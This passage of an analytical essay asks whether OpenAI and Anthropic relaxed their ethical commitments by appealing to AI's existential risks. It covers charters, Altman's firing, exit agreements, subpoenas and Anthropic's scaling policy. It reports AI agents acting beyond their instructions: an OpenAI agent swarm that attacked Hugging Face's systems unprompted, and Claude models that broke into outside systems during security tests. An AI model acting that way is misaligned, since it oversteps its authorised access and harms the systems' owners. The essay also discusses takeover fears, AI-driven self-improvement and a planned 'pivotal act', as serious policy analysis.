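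The founders hoped that a nonprofit would keep money from distorting the project. They announced a lab with no obligation to generate financial returns, and Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI affirmed its duty to humanity and promised to help a safer rival, minimise conflicts of interest and avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

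### What the founders said in private

The founders stressed openness in public. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman telling the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be "made freely available to everyone". Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) compared the plan to sending every household instructions for a nuclear weapon that destroys a hemisphere if someone builds it slightly wrong.

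A correspondent sent Musk the essay, and on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever answered it in an email to the other founders. He wrote that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

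Sutskever's first reason was about safety, and he gave it years before OpenAI had anything to sell. The second is harder to defend, since researchers may have joined because of an openness that the founders expected to abandon. But the founders did not hide the plan for long. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at Wired, saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In its charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less. When it withheld the technical details of its GPT-4 model in 2023, it cited both safety and "the competitive landscape". OpenAI did relax a rule and cite the stakes, but it gave notice and also admitted to a commercial motive.

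The founders' messages about money are harder to defend. By 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman that September. In it, they warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over the technology, and asked Altman whether building it was "truly your primary motivation". They also admitted that the prospect of making money had driven their own decisions, and that they had kept quiet about their worries because they feared losing their partners.

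Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and in November he and Brockman gave Musk further assurances. Brockman then wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", according to Fortune (2026). A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose. In September, Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

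Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) quotes that entry and his sworn testimony that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "definitely mattered".

Brockman's notes are unusual because they record both his rule and his motives at the time of the decision. The motives he recorded were money and getting away from Musk, and the best-known entries don't mention extinction. It is less clear that he broke the rule. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, sixteen months after the assurances, and Altman wanted to discuss a version of it with Musk as early as March 2018. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's suit, thought the notes could suggest an intent to deceive; ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026)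 reproduces the passage. OpenAI responded with longer extracts and accused Musk of quoting selectively.

Almost three months after those notes, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He wrote that to keep it, they should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He may have been sincere, but he had also noticed that a reputation for putting humanity first would help OpenAI compete.

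### The directors who fired Altman

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November. Sutskever, who sat on the board, gave him the news (Mollman, 2023). The other directors behind the decision were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

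The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had misinformed them about safety procedures. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside review had found that worries about product safety or security did not cause the firing.

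Critics accused the directors of the same lack of candour. The directors gave Altman no warning or chance to respond, and told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public. Sutskever later testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct and sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. Toner said the directors acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them.

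In their letter, employees complained that directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". OpenAI's own agreements supported that position. When it set up its for-profit arm, investors and employees signed agreements that the arm's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

It is hard to name a rule that the directors had accepted and then broke. Boards often dismiss chief executives without notice for the reason Toner gave, and most of those boards have no mission to protect humanity. The directors' conduct afterwards is harder to defend, because they asked hundreds of people to accept a decision that could wipe out their savings and would not explain it. Fear of a lawsuit could explain that silence as easily as fear of AI.

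The outside review might have settled who had misled whom. OpenAI published a summary of it in March 2024, which described a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The investigators never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew, which summarised a New Yorker investigation in April 2026. Outsiders therefore have to choose between the directors' account and a summary of a few paragraphs from OpenAI, which had reinstated Altman.

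### The price of leaving quietly

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many employees was most of what they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast how AI might develop, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

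Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, but it does not prove he lied, because busy executives sign papers they have not read. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

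Nobody at OpenAI seems to have defended these agreements by citing the danger of AI. The company could have argued that careless talk by former staff would help reckless competitors. But a confidentiality clause would have been enough to protect dangerous technical secrets, and these agreements covered criticism in general.

Other technology companies also pay for silence. In 2025 Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement, used a severance agreement to get an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her critical memoir. OpenAI's threat to take away equity that people had already earned was unusually harsh, but a company could make such a threat just to protect its reputation. Existential stakes explain this episode less than any of the others.

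### From a capped return to an ordinary share

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 as a compromise. It said it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit but feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. It therefore capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and left the nonprofit in control. One who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

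In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove both protections, arguing that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares. Former employees and charities objected. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the caps. When it completed the change that October, the nonprofit held about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors, although nearly the same people then sat on both boards.

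OpenAI can fairly say that it gave the mission as its reason from the start. OpenAI (2024) says the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. The emails support this account. Musk himself wrote in December 2018, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." A 26 per cent stake, valued by OpenAI at about $130 billion, is also worth far more than any donor would have given.

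OpenAI's mission explains why it needed money better than it explains why it lifted the caps on investors' returns. A cap costs investors nothing unless the company succeeds on an enormous scale. In 2019 OpenAI expected that such success would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff, and it promised the rest to the nonprofit. When it lifted the caps, it gave up part of humanity's share in the outcome they were designed for. Perhaps no one would have invested with the caps in place, but then OpenAI let investors' terms override its promise.

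Nonprofits whose work had nothing to do with extinction have made similar changes. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, moved its business into a for-profit company in the 1990s to raise capital, and eventually gave about $3 billion to charitable foundations under pressure from regulators. It changed because it needed to keep up with richer competitors, and the same need could have changed OpenAI even if nobody there had feared AI.

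### Musk's suit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charitable purpose and enriching themselves. At the three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he told jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Brockman revealed that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

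OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control. Its lawyers said it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. Altman also appealed to the mission, testifying that the founders had not wanted any one person to control such powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are".

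On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (The American Bazaar). Musk said he would appeal.

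Musk was a poor advocate for the nonprofit. In November 2015 he suggested that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would be better, in 2017 he wanted a majority of a for-profit OpenAI, and in 2023 he founded a rival, xAI. His hypocrisy shows how readily both sides cited humanity's interests to argue for their own control, though it does not excuse OpenAI.

### Subpoenas for critics

OpenAI used the suit to demand documents from groups that had criticised the company. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Encode is a small group that supported SB 53, California's bill requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices. According to Platformer, OpenAI was investigating whether Musk directed or influenced nonprofits.

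Calvin made the matter public in October 2025, saying that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had demanded a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits.

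Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side in the case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding such groups. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk was not funding them. A question about Musk's money would have been fair in a lawsuit against Musk, especially to a group that had filed a brief. Messages with legislators about a transparency bill were much less relevant to the case. Encode objected to handing them over, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

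OpenAI's stated reason for the subpoenas was the litigation, though it has also described Musk's campaign as an attempt to undermine its mission, which could make resisting his supposed allies look like a service to humanity. The clearest appeal to the mission came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who disliked the subpoenas and saw higher stakes as a reason for stricter conduct. Saying that he might be risking his career, he wrote publicly that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", because it had a duty to all of humanity.

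In an early email to Musk, Altman wrote that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". By 2026 OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and for a weaker AI law in the European Union, and had backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Both the lobbying and the subpoenas look like an ordinary company protecting itself. In 2018 the agricultural company Monsanto demanded years of internal messages from Avaaz, a campaign group that opposed its weedkiller, but a New York judge refused to enforce the demand. Monsanto was defending a product in court and did not need to believe that the world was at stake to make such a demand.

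### Computing power and the pace of launches

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which was to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, mostly on old hardware. If fear of human extinction had led OpenAI to relax its rules, one would expect the company to have been more generous to the staff trying to prevent extinction.

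The pledge covered four years, but OpenAI disbanded the team after less than one, so it could no longer say that the rest was still to come. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An executive could still argue that a lab has to stay ahead to make AI safe, and needs its chips for that. But only a strange reading of the mission would justify giving the work on extinction a tenth or less of its promised share.

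Altman's beliefs may also have changed. In a New Yorker interview quoted by Tech Brew, he said his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety. If he no longer has the fear he described in 2015, it cannot be driving his recent decisions, and listeners have more reason to suspect that OpenAI's current appeals to the danger are a pretext.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI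 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage and mentions his example, a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it does not fully address Robinson's complaint, because he had described a company that improves its safeguards after each failure. He blamed the rush from one launch to the next, which leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A software company has many reasons to rush, whatever it thinks about extinction. Robinson argued that ordinary commercial habits are too careless for AI, and he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

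## Did Anthropic loosen its promises to stay at the frontier, and can that be defended?

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. They also thought they would need advanced AI to study in order to make it safe. Building it costs billions of dollars, so Anthropic had to compete for customers with the companies whose haste worried its founders. It has since changed several of its own rules, usually arguing that it can do more good at the frontier than behind it.

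### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In its March 2023 statement of core views, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the early customers. Anthropic began offering Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

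Anthropic told investors something different. In April 2023, TechCrunch described a pitch in which the company predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If Anthropic believed this, it is unlikely to have planned to stay slightly behind its competitors.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests, and some people in AI safety accused it of breaking a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, said that talking to Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. People at Anthropic have disputed that the company ever promised this. The 2023 statement doesn't settle whether it did, because it expresses a wish and is mainly about publishing research.

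The accusation therefore fails the first part of the four-part test, unless private assurances count as a stated rule. People who invested or took jobs because of those assurances may still fairly complain that Anthropic let them believe something convenient for the company.

### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy was a much firmer commitment. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models outgrew its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new ones until the safeguards caught up.

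That version also had an exception much like Walzer's supreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine loosening its limits substantially, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Later versions made it easier to depart from the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. In May 2025 it amended the stronger security standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing a model that needed that standard.

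In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

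Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that with the change Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* focused more on the effect on other companies. It described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

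A precommitment is supposed to hold when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic can say that it did not break a promise in the ordinary sense, because it changed the policy openly and had never had to pause under it. But a gambler who promises his wife that he will leave the casino once he has lost £200, then phones her when he has lost £190 to say the limit was too rigid, has not broken his word either, and she would be right to trust his next limit less.

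This case meets the first three parts of the test better than anything in OpenAI's history or the FTX affair. Anthropic published a rule, abandoned it, and said when it did so that keeping the rule could make the world less safe. Anthropic already knew in 2023, as others did, that rivals might not pause, but it made an exception only for an imminent catastrophe. By 2026 it treated ordinary competition as enough reason to abandon the rule.

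The fourth part is harder to meet. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition pushed Anthropic and OpenAI the same way. The leaders of both had also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so comparing the companies can't show whether believing in that risk made a difference.

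Anthropic's other decisions that month give conflicting evidence about its motives. It raised $30 billion from investors, who had reason to dislike a pledge to pause. It also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by moving to cut it off from defence work. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have dropped these limits as well as the pledge. One difference is that keeping the pledge could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, whereas losing a military customer would not.

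### Money from the Gulf

Amodei explained his reasoning most openly in a staff memo that he did not expect outsiders to read, which WIRED published in July 2025. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

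Anthropic had previously been more selective about its investors. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the company ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, although an Abu Dhabi fund bought a large block. Amodei had also argued publicly that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. In the memo he tried to keep part of that position. He still opposed building the most powerful data centres in the Gulf, but Anthropic would accept money that came with no control over the company. He expected critics to call this hypocrisy and thought they would be missing the difference between taking the money and building the data centres.

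He also saw that investors who might put in more money later would have some influence even without votes, and that the largest sums might be hard to raise without further concessions. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making more concessions, and to refuse any that investors asked for. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, helped lead the one in February 2026.

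The memo is valuable evidence because Amodei wrote it at the time, for colleagues, and included the reasons against his decision. He seems to have relaxed a scruple he really had. But he justified the decision by the need to stay at the frontier, which bears on human survival only if Anthropic's presence there makes everyone safer. OpenAI and Musk's xAI also took Gulf money, so the cost of computing power explains the decision well enough. Anthropic seems more unusual in that its chief executive felt he owed his staff a moral argument for the decision.

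### A call to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that the whole industry was moving too fast. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

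He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

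Anthropic committed only to the first. AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reported that Altman promised to adopt one of the proposals and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he did not promise to delay any of Anthropic's own models while rivals carried on. If the company rushed out a new model soon afterwards, it would not break any promise in the essay, though people who had read only the title might feel misled. He had given up one unilateral commitment in February and was careful not to make another.

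He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers, he argued, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, and an extra year or two became useful only once there were capable models to study. The argument is serious, but it suits a company that spent those years catching up. It also leaves out what governments could have done with the time, such as preparing the agreements that his second and third steps now require.

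### The draft bill

A month later the press obtained a bill that Anthropic had drafted and given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI safety law. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company's draft bill did not set such a standard. In his view, a government facing a dangerous model should be able to take it down first and argue in court afterwards. Under the bill, a company would choose its own evaluator, which would probably be the government's only source of information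 inside the company. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as a way to start a discussion. He pointed out that its definition of a catastrophic risk came from California law. He argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it restrained the states. He promised to revise the language to let states keep more of their powers.

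The draft is poor evidence that existential stakes loosened anyone's ethics. Companies often give legislators a draft that suits them and call it a compromise, and Cimino defended this one by appealing to what Congress would pass and did not claim that humanity's survival required a weak bill. The draft does bear on whether Anthropic deserves the trust it asks for, because a company that says it cannot slow down alone should want a law that could make everyone slow down.

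Amodei moved some way towards his critics in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. He may have planned to do this anyway, or he may have been responding to the criticism.

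### The case against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published that same month, accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges "quietly" and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It ends by rejecting Anthropic's pursuit of power "in the name of the greater good", which comes close to accusing the company of naive consequentialism. Its signatories, who don't share a view of AI, include the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI, the philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for wanting AI to go faster. Some presumably object to the danger and others to the company's claim to be more responsible than everyone else.

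Anthropic announced the February change and Time covered it, so it is unfair to say the change was made "quietly". The word fits the amendment on insiders better. The statement is also right that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while working on it, and Amodei does not deny this.

Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had received OpenAI's subpoena, made a more specific criticism on 19 October. He wrote that Anthropic's response to the leak still did not address the central issue, and he listed nine things the company had done over the past year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and summarises the reply Amodei posted two days later.

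| Calvin's points | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is building its own chip team, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, lets Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | These are ordinary business and began before the call for pacing |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and added a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on using models internally | The company needs flexibility |
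| It sent Congress a misleading letter about Claude's break-ins, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

In the letter, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, were best understood as a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back that explanation. This comes closest to a breach of honesty of anything on Calvin's list, since legislators were relying on the company to tell them what its models had done. But a company embarrassed by a faulty product has an obvious reason to blame the test, and there is no sign that anyone defended the wording by citing humanity's survival.

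Amodei's first answer is weaker than it looks. The chip team and the computing deals may be ordinary business, but letting Claude do more of Anthropic's research is what he gave in his September essay as the first reason to slow down. Anthropic began doing this before the essay, which shows that he was not a hypocrite in September but doesn't explain why the company should continue.

### Amodei's list

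Amodei replied with nine decisions of his own from the same year, all of which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

- It supported SB 53, California's transparency law, when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put strict biological safeguards on its models, which get in the way of legitimate biologists and which rivals use as a selling point against it.
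- It held back its Mythos models from February to June.
- It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its proposals for regulation.
- It fought the Pentagon over the use of Claude.
- It supported controls on exporting advanced chips.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published long reports on its models and their risks.
- It gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

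The delay to Mythos is the best evidence on the list. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards. Cynics reply that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is somewhat sympathetic to them, noting that the company publicly released a version with guardrails only two months after announcing the preview. Still, Anthropic could have had the publicity without giving up four months of sales.

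Other items are more ambiguous. Export controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a transparency law is less of a burden for a company that already publishes long reports. Amodei acknowledged that someone could find an ulterior motive for every decision. Mowshowitz did not think any of the decisions was a nefarious scheme, but he suspected that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

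It is easier to judge whether the stakes are a reason or a pretext when safety and money conflict. Anthropic chose the more expensive option in its decisions about Mythos, the Pentagon and Chinese customers, and it says the last of these meant giving up several hundred million dollars. That is hard to reconcile with the view that its talk of danger is only marketing. In its decisions about the pause and the Gulf money, it chose the option that kept it competitive. One reading consistent with all of these decisions is that Anthropic will give up money for its principles unless doing so would mean losing its place at the frontier. People who believe that its presence there protects humanity would behave that way, but so would fairly decent people who badly want to win.

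A commentator whom White quotes in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* thinks the safety justifications work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". The company sincerely believes nobody else is worried enough, and this belief "excuses decision after decision". On that account, Anthropic's sacrifices don't reassure anyone about its other choices. Sincere people may relax a rule more readily than cynics, who know they are making an excuse.

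### Why a worried person might build it

The ethical argument for Anthropic is that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does, that a company at the frontier can influence those rivals and governments in ways a small institute can't, and that researchers need frontier models to discover how such models fail.

As an example of Anthropic's influence on other companies, Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks resembling the Responsible Scaling Policy within nine months of its first version, although governments were also asking for such policies.

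If this mechanism is as strong as Amodei says, it can also spread weaker commitments. A rival that copied Anthropic's promise to pause can copy its decision to withdraw the promise, and can point out that even the most safety-minded company found it impractical. A stronger argument for Anthropic's influence is therefore also a reason to think the February change did more harm.

Amodei also admits that leading the field gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That makes Anthropic's comment about second place odd, and it weakens the case for giving up a rule whenever it threatens the lead.

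Another defence of taking part compares spending on safety with spending on capabilities. Samin, who runs a small AI governance institute, had urged Anthropic's staff to stop making its models more capable, because he thought the company's part in the race would kill everyone sooner and with higher probability. Someone replied that the whole field spends roughly $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. If a new company added $1 billion to safety and $10 billion to capabilities, safety spending would rise elevenfold and capabilities spending by only 5 per cent.

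This argument is persuasive if money buys progress on alignment and capabilities at similar rates. Another participant doubted that it does, because researchers had made little progress on alignment in over 20 years, and some of what they learn also makes models more capable. The calculation also leaves out how rivals respond. If the company's success leads them to spend another $50 billion to keep up, the company has increased capabilities spending by 30 per cent instead of 5.

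### How sure does one have to be?

Not everyone at Anthropic thinks the argument is safe. One employee puts the chance of a horrible mistake near 25 per cent. If Anthropic's strategy has a 75 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction and a 25 per cent chance of raising it, taking part lowers the risk on average only if failure would raise it by less than three times as much as success would lower it. For example, if success would lower the risk by one percentage point, the gamble is worthwhile if failure would raise it by two points, but not if failure would raise it by four.

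Nobody can measure either number. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so a small error in the estimate changes whether the company counts as one of the best organisations in history or one of the worst. Most of the people who make the estimate have already decided to join the company.

Before joining Anthropic from Open Philanthropy in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote down his reasons. He thought that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined because he could help design Claude's character and because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

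Carlsmith also thought that a safety researcher at Anthropic might make the world better even if the company made it worse overall. That seems right for someone whose work would not otherwise happen. But the argument covers fewer people than one might hope, because a reputation for employing serious safety researchers also helps a company recruit engineers and reassure governments. He acknowledged that his joining might lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and he published his doubts partly to prevent that.

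Yoshua Bengio took the opposite view in October 2026, when he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Later that month, in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) attacked what he saw as a growing consensus that worried companies must stop unilaterally and worried employees must quit. He agreed that a global pause offered the best chance of survival, but wanted a backup in case it failed.

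In Alexander's backup plan, the companies that take the danger seriously pause together when they are close to superintelligence. If they are six months ahead of the nearest careless rival, they spend those six months on safety research, using the most advanced AI they can still control, and release their system only just before the rival would overtake them. People in the field call this burning the lead. If the careful companies had already closed, they would have no lead to burn, and the careless one would reach superintelligence first.

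### Can the plan work?

The plan requires Anthropic to have a substantial lead and to give it up when the time comes. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay posted under the name CA23 (2026), doubts that Anthropic will have such a lead. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use up its lead on safety research, and then finish building superintelligence. Finally, it would gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous system.

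CA23 begins with the points in Anthropic's favour. Lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic's plan is one of the few that anyone has worked out to the end. If alignment turns out to be easy, that plan may even be the best one. Commercial success brings political influence, Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

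One objection is that Anthropic may have too little lead to use for safety research. As things stand, CA23 expects it to have less than a month. Even the several-month lead that Amodei says he partly gave up over Mythos would not leave time for much research on a problem that two decades of work have not solved. Anthropic itself says that by October the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, only eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos.

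Amodei rejects this description of his strategy. He writes that a race to the top means setting an example that competitors find it in their interest to follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. That may be what he intends, but we can't tell from Anthropic's conduct so far which strategy it is following. Until the last few months of the race, the two require almost the same conduct, because under either one Anthropic has to raise as much money and buy as many chips as its competitors, and train models as good as theirs.

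The abandoned pause matters most for the second requirement, which is about character. Giving up a lead over rivals just before superintelligence would be a much greater sacrifice than anything the 2023 policy required of Anthropic, and the company withdrew its promise to make the smaller sacrifice before it ever had to keep it. Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", but he does not say what evidence would convince him. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

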